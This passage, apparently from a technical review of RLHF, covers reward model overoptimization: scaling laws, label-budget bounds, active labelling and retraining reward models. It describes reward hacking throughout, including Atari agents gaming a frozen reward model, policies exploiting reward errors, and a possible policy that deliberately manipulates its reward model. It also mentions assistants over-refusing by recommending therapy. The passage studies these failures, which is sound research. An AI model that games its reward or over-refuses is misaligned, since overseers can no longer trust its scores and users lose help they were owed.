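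*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical account of the method, also makes the more general point that a reward model's good fit to the preference data does not by itself guarantee anything once a developer uses the model as an optimization target.

Gao and colleagues use these explanations to interpret their formulas. They attribute the difference between the proxy's slope and $\alpha$ to ordinary noise, and the $\beta$ term mostly to failures on unfamiliar outputs, but they did not separate the two kinds of error experimentally. They also expect another kind of failure, in which a capable policy deliberately manipulates its reward model. Their models were too weak to do this, and they warn that their formulas may not hold when it happens.

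Quality doesn't always rise and then fall when a reward model is flawed. Wahi cites a 2025 analysis of best-of-n and related methods by Khalaf and colleagues, in which quality can also improve throughout, decline immediately, or decline and then recover. The outcome depends on where the reward model's errors are. If the overrated output in the example had been common at the start, quality could have declined immediately.

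### What a gold model cannot show about people

The gold model's labels are correct by definition, so an experiment that uses them has no judgment gap or interest gap. Even for the prediction gap, a gold model is an imperfect substitute for people.

The riddle shows one reason. The gold model scored "a pothole", the best-of-30,000 answer, at 0.55 and the correct answer, "a sponge", at 0.48. Most people would disagree with that ranking. The proxy and the gold model are both built on GPT-3, and the proxy learned from the gold model's labels. When they share a mistake, the experiment counts it as quality. Gao and colleagues list correlation between reward models as a reason their results might not carry over to real labelers. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* notes that even reward models with different pretraining share some failures.

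The gold model is also a trained model and has its own limits. At a large divergence, the policy may produce text of a kind that neither reward model was trained on, so the far end of the gold curve is the least trustworthy.

People are also much less consistent than a gold model. *AlpacaFarm* (2023), a simulator that uses language models in place of human labelers, tested whether this matters by training policies on labels from crowdworkers and, separately, on labels from GPT-4 with a single prompt. By the usual measure, agreement with other people, GPT-4 was about as good as a person. It matched the majority view of three people 65% of the time, and a fourth person matched it 66% of the time. But with human labels, quality rose and then fell as the policies scored higher, while with GPT-4's labels it kept rising. With GPT-4's labels, picking the best of 1,024 outputs (best-of-n) also looked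 far better than reinforcement learning. When people provided the labels and judged the outputs, reinforcement learning did better, winning 55% of comparisons with a reference model, while best-of-n won 51%.

The researchers think label noise explains the difference. A person's label differed from the majority of three others about 35% of the time, compared with 10% for GPT-4. When they mixed 13 simulated labelers and flipped a quarter of the labels at random, the decline returned. Gao and colleagues saw a decline even though their gold model had no noise, so noise isn't necessary. But noise probably makes the reward model worse for a given number of labels, so a proxy trained on human labels may peak earlier than the gold-model curves suggest.

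Later gold-model experiments only partly address this. Aouad and colleagues repeated theirs with random noise that changed 33.6% of the labels. That is close to the human rate, but the noise came from the Bradley-Terry formula, and people's mistakes are not all random. If a labeler consistently favors confident prose, collecting more labels will not average out the error. Aouad and colleagues leave tests with human preferences and with policy training to future work.

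Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, collected labels from a crowd for three simulated robot tasks (standing, walking and running) and compared them with the synthetic labels that researchers usually use. Policies trained on human labels did better early in training, but policies trained on synthetic labels did better at the end. The two kinds of label could also lead to similar policies without agreeing closely. In *AlpacaFarm*, results differed despite similar agreement, so agreement between labelers, though easy to measure, is a poor guide to how training will go.

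The general shape of the curve does not depend on gold models, because Stiennon and colleagues and *AlpacaFarm* both found it with human preferences. The position of the peak may not carry over, so a developer who took a safe divergence from Gao and colleagues' curves and applied it to a reward model trained on human labels would be guessing.

### The same curve in other methods

DPO and related methods train without a reward model, which would prevent overoptimization if its only cause were querying a faulty reward model during training. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested three of these methods on the Reddit summaries in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, using policies of 1 billion to 6.9 billion parameters and seven settings of the constraint on divergence. GPT-4 compared the policies' summaries with those in the dataset.

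As divergence increased, the win rates rose and then fell for all three methods. Some runs peaked after only a quarter of the data. The smallest policies declined almost immediately, while the largest showed little or no decline under one of the methods. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning and a quadratic in $d$, which is essentially their best-of-n formula, both fitted the results well, and the data were not enough to choose between them.

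Rafailov and colleagues attribute the problem to preference labels that fit many different policies. For example, a prompt might have three possible answers, where one labeler prefers the first to the second, another prefers the second to the first, and nobody has seen the third. A policy that splits its answers evenly between the first two fits these labels perfectly, and so does one that always gives the third. Real datasets cover a tiny fraction of possible answers, so training can move probability onto answers that no one has judged. Removing the reward model does not solve this problem, because it comes from the limited number of labels.

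The judge here was GPT-4, which has the limitations of any synthetic labeler. Those limitations also apply to the most detailed recent example, *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026). *Rubric Dropout* trained policies with a form of AI feedback, in which a cheap language model scored each answer against a written list of criteria. Every 20 steps, a stronger model from another company graded answers to test questions using the same kind of list. On medical questions, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score dropped more than 20 points from its peak by step 600.

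Yang and colleagues argue that a judge's strictness alone could not produce this pattern, because a constant bias would lower the whole curve without bending it. They concede that a judge whose errors change along with the policy could produce it. Their other evidence, such as answers becoming more uniform and template-like, makes that explanation less likely.

Other recent work has gone back to human ratings. Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, used collections of texts, including summaries and machine translations, that several people had rated. They treated one rater's scores as the proxy and the other raters' as the gold standard, or used a language model's scores as the proxy, and calculated what would happen if a policy produced the high-scoring texts more often. For small changes, they proved that the gain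 is approximately

$$A\sqrt{K} + BK,$$

where $K$ is the KL divergence. With $B$ negative, this is Gao and colleagues' best-of-n formula, derived this time instead of fitted. $A$ depends on how well the proxy correlates with human ratings overall, and $B$ on how people rate the texts towards the extremes of the proxy's scores. Two proxies with the same correlation can therefore have different curves.

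Coefficients estimated from 30% of the texts predicted the gain on the rest better than $A$ alone did. But Choi and colleagues tested this only up to a divergence of 0.1, which is less than the 0.19 that the standard formula gives for picking the better of two outputs. They also say that a negative $B$ means the gain is starting to level off and does not predict an eventual fall. In their one training experiment, which used DPO and a reward model as the judge, the policy achieved about half the gain that the idealised calculation gave for the same divergence.

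## How much training a fixed set of human labels supports

More labels let a developer optimise further against a reward model before quality falls, but Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for how much further. Aouad and colleagues propose that the best achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of $\min(\log M, K)$, where $M$ is the number of labelled comparisons and $K$ is the KL divergence the policy may reach. Because $M$ enters through its logarithm, each extra nat of useful divergence takes about 2.7 times as many labels.

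### Training as a selection problem

The law comes from a simple model with a large collection of possible outputs. Each output has a gold reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. For a given prompt, each output is a suitable answer with probability $p$, and the policy must pick one of the suitable outputs. The starting policy picks independently of the rewards, so its average reward is $\mu$. The trained policy can use $M$ preference labels on pairs of outputs chosen before the rewards or the prompt are known. The trained policy's gain $\Delta$ is its average reward minus $\mu$.

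Aouad and colleagues prove that if the policy's average divergence from the starting policy is at most $K$, then

$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The logarithm is natural and $K$ is in nats. The hardest symbol to connect to real training is $p$, the share of all outputs that suit a given prompt. Aouad and colleagues treat it as a rough measure of how well preference data carries over from one prompt to another, but their experiments do not estimate it.

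The formula contains two ceilings, one set by divergence and one by labels, and the lower one applies.

The divergence ceiling is a fact about bell curves. Sliding a bell curve to the right by $\Delta$ costs $\Delta^2/2\sigma^2$ nats, and no cheaper change raises its average by as much. A gain of one standard deviation therefore costs at least half a nat, and a gain of three costs at least 4.5. To prove this, Aouad and colleagues use a standard inequality: the average of any quantity $f$ under the new policy is at most the divergence plus the logarithm of the average of $e^f$ under the old one. They set $f = t(R-\mu)$, where $R$ is the reward of the chosen output and $t$ is any positive number. Under the starting policy, $R$ is an ordinary draw from the bell curve, so the average of $e^f$ is $e^{t^2\sigma^2/2}$. This gives

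$$t\Delta \le K + \frac{t^2\sigma^2}{2}.$$

Dividing by $t$ and choosing $t = \sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, which makes the right-hand side as small as possible, leaves $\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2K}$.

For the label ceiling, note that $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different outputs. Rewards are independent, so the labels carry no information about any other output, and picking an unlabelled one gains nothing on average. The policy can do no better than pick the best labelled output that suits the prompt, and on average at most $2pM$ of them do. Let $Z$ be the amount by which the best of these exceeds $\mu$, or zero if none does. A maximum cannot exceed a sum of positive terms, so $e^{tZ}$ is at most 1 plus the sum of $e^{t(R_i-\mu)}$ over the suitable labelled outputs. Taking averages, and then logarithms, gives

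$$t\,E[Z] \le \log(1+2pM) + \frac{t^2\sigma^2}{2}.$$

This is the earlier inequality with $\log(1+2pM)$ in place of $K$, so the same choice of $t$ gives the other half of the bound.

The ceiling applies to any reward model and any training method, whether or not the labels are noisy. It also applies when a reward model labels new pairs, because its pseudo-labels derive from the same $M$ comparisons and do not raise $M$.

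### From 10,000 labels to a million

Suppose one output in a thousand suits a given prompt, so $p = 0.001$. Ten thousand comparisons cover at most 20,000 outputs, of which about 20 suit the prompt. The natural logarithm of 21 is 3.04, so the gain cannot exceed $\sqrt{2 \times 3.04}$, or about 2.5 standard deviations.

| Comparisons | Labelled outputs that suit a prompt | Cap on the gain | Divergence at the cap | Equivalent best-of-n |
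|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 20 | 2.5σ | 3.0 nats | 56 |
| 100,000 | 200 | 3.3σ | 5.3 nats | 545 |
| 1,000,000 | 2,000 | 3.9σ | 7.6 nats | 5,440 |

The divergence column gives the point where $K$ equals the label term, beyond which more optimisation cannot raise the cap. With 10,000 labels, drawing 1,000 outputs per prompt instead of 56 takes 18 times the computing and leaves the cap unchanged.

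Ten times as many labels support about ten times as many draws, but each tenfold increase raises the cap by less than the one before. In the table, the first raises it by 0.8 standard deviations and the second by 0.6. A cap of 5 standard deviations would require about 134 million labels.

The last column uses the standard best-of-n formula, which Beirami and colleagues find accurate when $n^2$ times the probability of the most likely output is well below one. For 5,440 draws, the most likely output must have a probability far below 1 in 30 million, and one-word answers would not meet that condition.

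These budgets do not transfer directly to reinforcement learning, which tends to use more divergence for the same gain. A trained policy might therefore still be improving at 5 or 10 nats, past the stopping point implied by the table.

A bigger problem is that policies may fall far short of the caps. To show that policies can approach the bound, Aouad and colleagues rank $\sqrt{2M}$ outputs by comparing every pair. A million labels rank 1,414 outputs, but only one or two of those suit any given prompt, which leaves almost no choice. The proof requires $p\sqrt{2M}$ to be at least 4, which at $p = 0.001$ means 8 million labels. Even then, only about four ranked outputs suit a prompt, and picking the best of them gains roughly one standard deviation, compared with a cap of 4.4. The upper and lower bounds come within a factor of $\sqrt{2}$ of each other only as both budgets grow without limit.

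Under the theorem, quality also levels off with further optimisation rather than falling. The proxy in the construction is each output's expected gold reward given the labels, so a policy's average proxy score always equals its average gold score. Quality can fall only if the reward model overrates some outputs relative to the evidence, which can happen with ordinary fitting. In *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) construct a case where only one comparison links a particular pair of options. If that label is wrong, a policy that maximises the fitted rewards picks a worse option. A pessimistic policy, which lowers scores that few labels support, avoids this mistake as data accumulates.

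### How well the law fits

Aouad and colleagues took 1,000 prompts from a public chatbot-comparison site, about a third on coding. They sampled 600 outputs per prompt from a 4-billion-parameter model and had a 70-billion-parameter gold model label 300 pairs per prompt. They trained proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of these labels. Then they ran best-of-$n$ on 128 new prompts, with $n$ up to 8,192 (about 8 nats), and recorded the highest average gold reward that each proxy reached at any $n$.

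They fitted four formulas to these peaks, each with a free slope and intercept. The table gives the share of the variation that each formula accounts for in three of the best-of-n settings:

| Proxy and labels | $\sqrt{\log M}$ | $\log M$ | $\sqrt{M}$ | $M$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B, exact labels | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6B, noisy labels | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7B, noisy labels | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |

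With exact labels, the proposed law's fit was 0.989 for the 1.7-billion-parameter proxy and 0.972 for the largest proxy. The fits were lower with noisy labels, ranging from 0.947 to 0.963. The paper's headline range of 97% to 99% covers only the results with exact labels.

The $\sqrt{\log M}$ law fits barely better than a plain $\log M$, and slightly worse for the smallest proxy with noisy labels. Statistical tests could not distinguish the two formulas for that proxy, though they favoured the square root for the larger proxies with exact labels. The two curves have nearly the same shape over the tested range of 600 to 300,000 labels, but they would differ more at 30 million. Between 300,000 and 30 million labels, $\sqrt{\log M}$ predicts a further rise of 59% of the rise over the tested range, and $\log M$ predicts 74%. A law in $\sqrt{M}$ would predict more than nine times the rise over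 the tested range. The experiments are good evidence against growth that steep, but only weak evidence for $\sqrt{\log M}$ over $\log M$.

The square root comes from the shape of the bell curve's upper tail, so there is little reason to insist on it. If rewards had an exponential tail, the best of many draws would grow as the logarithm of the number of draws, without the square root. Aouad and colleagues plotted the gold scores for four prompts, and none followed a bell curve closely.

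The experiment also cannot separate the effect of more labels from the effect of more prompts. Each prompt contributed 300 comparisons, so the smallest dataset contained two prompts and the largest 1,000. A developer who collected one label on each of 300,000 prompts might see a different curve.

### When labels carry over to new outputs

Taken literally, the selection model predicts that these proxies should have gained nothing. The test prompts were new, so none of the labelled outputs were candidate answers to them, and if rewards were independent, the labels would have been useless. The whole measured gain therefore came from generalisation. The proxies had learned what good answers have in common, presumably with a lot of help from what they had already learned as language models. Automated labelling relies on this ability to generalise, which the theory does not include.

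So the fit does not confirm the theory's explanation. It is still informative because these reward models generalised, yet their returns were roughly logarithmic in all ten combinations of proxy size, label noise and optimisation method that Aouad and colleagues tried. Poor returns would be unsurprising if each label taught the reward model about only two outputs.

Both optimisation methods only selected or reweighted outputs the starting model had already written. A policy in reinforcement learning can learn to write things the starting model almost never would, and its peak could come earlier. As in other gold-model experiments, no person supplied a label.

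Some theories let one label inform many outputs. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) treats an output as a list of normally distributed features and its reward as a weighted sum of them. It proves that even with the true reward, the best of $n$ draws gains at most $\sqrt{2\log n}$ standard deviations, so extra sampling still brings slow returns. But there is no label ceiling on $n$, because every comparison helps to estimate the same weights. If the estimated reward has a correlation of 0.9 with the true one, best-of-$n$ keeps 90% of the possible gain however large $n$ becomes, and more labels raise that percentage.

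Real reward models do go wrong at high scores, so they are not this well behaved. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, assume much less. They take a reward model with an average squared error of $\varepsilon^2$ on the starting policy's outputs, and the errors can fall anywhere. Leaving out constants and logarithms, their guarantee is that best-of-n falls short of a given better policy by at most

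$$\frac{C}{N} + \varepsilon\sqrt{N},$$

where $C$ is larger when the starting policy rarely writes what the better policy would. More draws make it likelier that a good output is among them, but also that an overrated one is. The balance is best when $N$ is around $(C/\varepsilon)^{2/3}$. Huang and colleagues also prove that the harm from too many draws can be real, and give a pessimistic method whose guarantee does not worsen as $N$ grows.

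They assume a given error rather than deriving it from the number of labels. But if $\varepsilon^2$ shrinks in proportion to $1/M$, as in many simple statistical models, the best $N$ grows as the cube root of $M$. A thousand times as many labels would then support ten times as many draws. The corresponding divergence still grows as $\log M$, at a third of the rate in the selection model. This makes the logarithmic budget seem less likely to be an artifact of assuming independent rewards.

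Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026), in *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards*, ask when a finite number of labels is enough. In their setting, each output is either good or bad, and labellers mark the good ones in a batch. The learner then has to pick a good output for a new prompt. If at least a tenth of the starting policy's outputs are good, 46 draws contain a good one 99% of the time, and the remaining problem is to recognise it.

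Whether finitely many labels are enough for the learner depends on how flexible the set of possible reward functions is. The "alignment dimension" measures this flexibility. It is the length of the longest list of prompts, each with two answers, for which every way of choosing one good answer per prompt matches some reward function in the set. Hanneke and colleagues prove that finitely many labels suffice exactly when this dimension is finite. An unlimited collection of unrelated rewards has an infinite dimension, so no finite number of labels would be enough.

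Fewer labels are also enough when the goal is modest. Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*, fix the strength of the KL penalty and ask how many labels it takes to bring a policy within $\epsilon$ of the best possible value of the penalised objective. For small $\epsilon$ the number grows as $1/\epsilon$, rather than the $1/\epsilon^2$ of earlier analyses, so halving the shortfall takes twice the labels instead of four times. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) extends this to preferences that need not come from a single score. It attributes the result to the penalty, which keeps every candidate policy's probabilities within a bounded ratio of the starting policy's. This is compatible with logarithmic returns, because the target here stays fixed as labels accumulate. Doing a limited amount of optimisation well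 may take fairly few labels even if going further takes very many.

### Choosing which pairs to label

In the selection model, someone picks all the pairs before seeing any labels. Using earlier labels to choose each new pair would probably not raise the label ceiling, because nothing is known about an output before its first comparison, so the labelled outputs would be no better on average than the rest. But it could bring a policy much closer to the ceiling. For example, comparing every pair among 1,414 outputs takes about a million labels, but a standard sorting procedure that chooses comparisons this way can rank them with fewer than 15,000 if the labels are exact.

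Several theoretical results support carefully selecting which pairs humans label. *Provably Efficient Online RLHF with One-Pass Reward Modeling* (2025) shows that always querying the most uncertain pair gives a guarantee that doesn't depend on how well an existing dataset covers the outputs that matter. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) gives a selection method that, in some cases, needs close to the theoretical minimum number of labels. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (2024) argues that the choice of pairs has to be deliberate because a model that merely samples is unlikely to produce, say, a new and correct proof by chance.

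The number of labels can be a misleading measure of human effort. In *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026), 2,048 labels that each identified the best of 16 outputs trained a reward model as accurate as one trained on 8,192 ordinary pairs. A reward model supplied those preferences. If people had to find the best of 16 by comparing two outputs at a time, each label would take 15 comparisons, so the smaller dataset would require 30,720 comparisons instead of 8,192.

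The largest reported saving in labels comes from *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026), which trained a 9-billion-parameter policy while collecting labels on its outputs. The policy generated 16 outputs for each prompt. The reward model had 100 small extra components that each predicted which of two outputs would be preferred, and the system requested a label on the pair where these predictions varied most. For example, when a prompt asked whether a comment was positive or negative, the system selected "positive" and "Neutral", because comparing "Positive" with "Positive sentiment" would have provided almost no information.

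With fewer than 20,000 labels, this method matched a policy trained in the usual way on 200,000. Part of the saving came from continually updating both models rather than from choosing which pairs to label. A larger reward model fitted to human feedback supplied the labels and also evaluated the results. Asghari and colleagues project that a million labels collected their way would match a billion collected in advance, but this projection extends the ordinary method's curve to 5,000 times the data they tested.

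Even the measured saving would help a labelling budget more than it would improve quality. On the curve that Aouad and colleagues fitted, going from 20,000 labels to 200,000 gives about a third of the quality gain between 600 and 300,000.

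## Retraining the reward model as the policy changes

Part of the saving that Asghari and colleagues measured came from updating the reward model while the policy trained. Without updates, training can move the policy towards outputs unlike any that people have labelled, and the reward model's scores for those outputs are unreliable. This problem, called distribution shift, arises when a model is used on data that differ from its training data.

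Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) describe a reward model failure at Anthropic in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Their preference labels covered only text written by language models. Researchers then wrote two answers to a question about US presidential elections. One gave an incorrect number of electors, supposedly from a Google search, and the other was an admission of not knowing. The reward models strongly preferred the incorrect answer. Bai and colleagues suspect that this happened partly because the human-written answer was unlike the training data.

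### How a rare flaw becomes common

Suppose that 1 in 1,000 of the starting policy's summaries ends with a polite request for advice. People don't like this ending, but the reward model adds half a point for it. In 1,000 labelled pairs from the starting policy, only about two compare a summary that has the ending with one that doesn't, so one or two careless labels could cause this error.

If the summaries otherwise score the same, the exact solution of the RLHF objective with $\beta = 0.05$ multiplies the odds of the ending by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. The ending now appears in 96% of summaries. The policy's KL divergence from its starting point is about 6.4 nats, less than half that of the larger Reddit policy of Stiennon and colleagues.

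New labels on this policy's outputs would expose the mistake, because many more pairs would now compare summaries with and without the ending. How many depends on when people do the labelling:

| Share of summaries with the ending | Pairs per 1,000 that compare it with its absence |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2 |
| 50% | 500 |
| 96% | about 80 |
| 99.9% | 2 |

Labels collected very late are as uninformative about the ending as labels collected at the start, because by then almost every pair contains two summaries with the same flaw. Pairing the current policy's outputs with an older version's would help. At 96%, more than 950 of every 1,000 such pairs would contain one summary with the ending and one without it.

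### Stopping early and staying close

A developer can also keep the reward model fixed and use a stronger KL penalty to limit how far the policy moves throughout the run. With $\beta$ at 0.5 instead of 0.05, the polite ending would appear in only 0.3% of summaries. But the penalty applies to every change in the policy's probabilities, so it would hold back a real improvement worth half a point just as much. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty worked like early stopping and did not raise the peak gold score.

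Stopping early needs no extra labels either, but the developer has to know when to stop. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, limited the use of preference rewards when it trained its reasoning model R1. Most of the reinforcement learning relied on rule-based checks, such as verifying a final answer or running the code. According to BestHub's *How DeepSeek‑R1's Reinforcement Learning Earned a Nature Cover*, an online summary of the work, DeepSeek used reward models for helpfulness and safety only in the final 400 steps of the last reinforcement learning stage. The helpfulness model scored only the final summary, not the reasoning before it.

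*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), later published in *Nature* as *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), describes reward hacking with the helpfulness reward model. This hacking can show up as worse performance on complex reasoning. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey whose later versions cover R1, argues that adding preference rewards was feasible only because earlier stages had made the model's reasoning solid.

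DeepSeek could check reasoning against correct answers, so it could notice some of the damage without collecting human preferences. A developer training a model to write condolence letters has no correct answers to check against. The figure of 400 steps would also be a poor guide for other developers, because it is specific to DeepSeek's reward models and training settings.

Retraining the reward model would have been awkward on DeepSeek's schedule. R1's training took about 80 hours on 512 GPUs, so a week's wait for fresh labels would have been about twice as long. The developers had also abandoned an early plan for a reward model that scored intermediate reasoning steps. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) recounts their objection that such a model "inevitably leads to reward hacking" and needs a retraining pipeline.

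A refresh means collecting new labels and retraining the reward model on them. It costs more than stopping early or keeping the policy close to its starting point, but it is the only one of the three that corrects the reward model's scores. The other two can only keep the policy where the existing scores are still reliable.

### Frozen reward models in Atari games

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues compared a frozen reward model with one that kept learning in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018). They first trained agents on nine Atari games using both expert demonstrations and preference labels. On the full schedule, they collected 500 labels before the main training and 6,300 during it. The reward model kept training on all the labels collected so far. In most experiments, software supplied the labels by comparing the true game scores of two clips, each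 about 1.7 seconds long.

The researchers then froze the reward model from the best of these runs and used it to train a new agent from scratch. This model had learned from labels spread over a whole successful run, while the one in Christiano and colleagues' Pong test had learned only from labels of early play. One might therefore have expected the new agent to learn faster than the original one, whose reward model had to improve along with it.

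The new agent did not do significantly better in any of the nine games, and it did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. The reward model's scores for its play kept rising while its real score collapsed, because the agent had found ways to earn reward that had little to do with playing well. The labels described the first agent's play, and the new agent probably reached situations that the first had rarely or never been in. A reward model that is good enough to train one agent can therefore still fail when it is used to train another.

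Ibarz and colleagues found persistent reward hacking only when the reward model was frozen. Agents with a continually trained reward model sometimes exploited it too, particularly when the labels were noisy, but their performance recovered. Once an exploit became common in the agent's play, it appeared in the clips sent for labelling, and retraining on the new labels lowered its reward.

The researchers had added all three games because they are hard to explore, so the size of the effect may not be typical. The choice of labeller also mattered. In the runs with human labels, contractors tended to prefer clips where the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction. This created what the researchers call "reward pits", in which the agent repeated fruitless behaviour. More labels from the same contractors might not have fixed this, because they had the same habit.

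### Weekly retraining at Anthropic

Four years later, Bai and colleagues tested refreshes on chat assistants with up to 52 billion parameters, using human labels. They also looked for the point at which a fixed reward model becomes unreliable. For this, they split labels from outside the refreshes in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. One scored the policy's outputs during reinforcement learning, and the other scored the same outputs without affecting training.

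Two reward models, each trained on half of the preference labels, gave the policy's responses similar average scores at first. After about 150,000 training samples, the reward model used to train the policy began to give higher average scores than the other, because the policy had started to exploit errors specific to that model's half of the labels. Larger reward models were less vulnerable to this than smaller ones.

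This test needs no new labels, so it is an attractive way to decide when to stop training or refresh the reward model. But each reward model is trained on only half the data, and both halves contain the same kinds of output. If neither half includes enough polite endings to show that people dislike them, both models may overrate them and agree throughout the run. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that such shared failures make the test inconclusive. It can show that training has gone too far, but it can't rule that out when the two models agree.

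To update the reward model, the researchers put their best policies into a chat interface, where crowdworkers talked to them and picked the better of two replies at each turn. They added the new comparisons to the old ones, trained new reward models and policies from scratch, and put those policies into the interface. They repeated this roughly once a week for about five weeks.

| Source of the replies | Helpfulness comparisons |
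|---|---|
| Initial model | 44,000 |
| Best-of-n, usually the best of 16 | 52,000 |
| Policies from reinforcement learning, updated weekly | 22,000 |

Reinforcement learning makes a policy's outputs less varied, so people have fewer differences to compare. The researchers therefore used several versions of the policy in the interface at once, including snapshots from different rounds and different points in training. In the summary example, this would have produced more pairs in which only one summary had the ending.

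Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policies trained with the weekly data, but those policies also had about 20% more labels and better training settings. So Bai and colleagues compared two policies that differed only in their reward models' training data. One reward model was trained on 44,000 comparisons from the initial model. The other was trained on the same total, with about 15,000 from each of the three sources. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy.

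This is strong evidence that the source of the labelled outputs matters as well as the number of labels. It doesn't show how much the weekly refreshes contributed, because another third of the mixture came from best-of-n sampling, which needs no reinforcement learning. The crowdworkers also changed during the project, and the researchers think the quality of their work probably improved, so some of the benefit may have come from better labelling in the later data.

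Even with retraining, the reward model predicted much more improvement than crowdworkers found when they compared snapshots of the final policy. Much of the discrepancy came from a different distribution shift, in the conversations themselves. During training, the policy wrote one reply at the end of a conversation that other models had produced, but in the crowdworkers' tests, the models being compared wrote every reply.

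The final reward model was also less accurate on newer data. It predicted people's choices 74% of the time for pairs of replies from the initial model, 70% for best-of-n pairs and 67% for pairs from the weekly policies. As the policy improves, people choose between two fairly good replies, and those choices are harder to predict. Later rounds of retraining may therefore bring less improvement per label, even though their labels cover the outputs that matter most.

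Fresh labels also have to cover the right behaviour. Earlier in the project, many policies overreacted to anything sensitive, for example by recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. Crowdworkers testing for harmful behaviour had been asked to pick the more harmful reply, and the conversation continued from that reply. The labels therefore taught the models what to avoid but contained few examples of a thoughtful reply to a harmful request. The weekly data could not correct this because it had no comparisons of this type. The researchers partly fixed the problem by using more prompts about helpfulness, and recommended that people pick the best reply in future.

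Refreshing the reward model soon became common. *RLHF Workflow* (2024) credits Anthropic's Claude and Meta's Llama 2 with showing that repeated rounds can significantly improve a model, but notes that outsiders cannot fully access the data and training details. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a review of RLHF, calls the procedure effective but "naturally expensive and time-consuming". The limited access and the expense are both good reasons to study refreshes in simulation.

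### Four rounds with a simulated labeller

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) retrained the reward model over four rounds, using a gold model of 7 billion parameters from *AlpacaFarm* to label preferences. The policy had 410 million parameters and the reward models had 70 million or 160 million. In each round, the current policy wrote two answers to each of 1,000 instructions, and the gold model labelled the pairs. The researchers then trained a new reward model and optimised a policy against it for 6,000 steps. They ran most versions with eight random seeds and one with four, because computing power was limited.

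Their KL penalty coefficient was only 0.0001. At a divergence of 200 nats, that subtracts 0.02 points from the score, so the penalty barely restrained the policy. Bai and colleagues had used 0.001 and suspected they could have dropped the penalty. Both studies therefore test retraining the reward model largely without the help of a KL penalty.

A developer running several rounds has to decide what to carry over from one to the next. Wolf and colleagues varied three things:

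| What carries over | Options | Result by the fourth round |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | Newest round only, all rounds pooled, or a fixed-size sample from all rounds | Pooling did best, and sampling slightly beat using the newest round |
| Reward models | Newest model, average score of all models, lowest score of any model, or one model with averaged parameters | Little difference at 70 million parameters, but the average and lowest scores did much better at 160 million |
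| Starting policy | Original policy, last round's policy, or a blend | Restarting from the original was the most reliable |

The best combination pooled all the labels and restarted the policy from its original version in every round. With each round, the gap between the proxy and gold scores narrowed, and the gold score at a given divergence rose. Pooling helped most between about 50 and 200 nats of divergence. Past 200 nats, the first-round policy's gold score fell below zero, while the later policies stayed above it under all three ways of combining labels.

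Pooling may help both by adding fresh labels and by increasing the total number of labels. By the fourth round, the pooled reward model had four times as much data as the first-round model, and Gao and colleagues had already shown that more data delays overoptimization. Without pooling, the fourth-round reward model was trained only on the newest labels and had the same amount of data as the first-round model, but the policy trained on it did much better. This suggests that fresh labels help even when the training set stays the same size, although this version had only four seeds.

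Developers should keep the old labels. Doing so mainly adds computing time, since training takes longer as the pool of labels grows, while discarding them wastes work that people have already done. Earlier projects also pooled their labels. For example, *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes two rounds of training an agent to build towers, in which the researchers added the second round of human feedback to the first.

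### Why the gains level off

For most versions, the gains shrank after about three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after four whatever the researchers tried. They also compared the full distributions of proxy and gold scores, since two reward models can give similar scores on average but differ on the highest-scoring outputs. In every round, the difference between the distributions grew again once the policy had moved far enough, so retraining the reward model delayed the failure but did not prevent it.

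The plateau after three rounds may come from the experiment's setup rather than a natural limit on refreshing. With pooling, each round adds 1,000 labels to the total. If returns are roughly logarithmic, as Aouad and colleagues found, going from 1,000 labels to 2,000 helps more than twice as much as going from 3,000 to 4,000, so some levelling off would happen even if every label were equally fresh. The reward models were also tiny, and the larger ones consistently did better. A developer with a bigger reward model and 20,000 new labels per round might see the plateau much later, or at a higher level.

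Repeated retraining is also not guaranteed to reach a stable reward model, meaning one that stays the same when retrained on the outputs of the policy it produced. Wolf and colleagues draw on a theorem from work on performative prediction, the study of models whose use changes the data they are meant to predict. The theorem guarantees steady progress towards a stable model if, among other conditions, a small change to the model causes only a small change in the data. Reinforcement learning generally breaks this condition. In the summary example, raising the reward for one ending by 0.1 points multiplies its odds by 7.4. Correcting one mistake can therefore push the policy quickly towards another.

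### When a refresh comes too late

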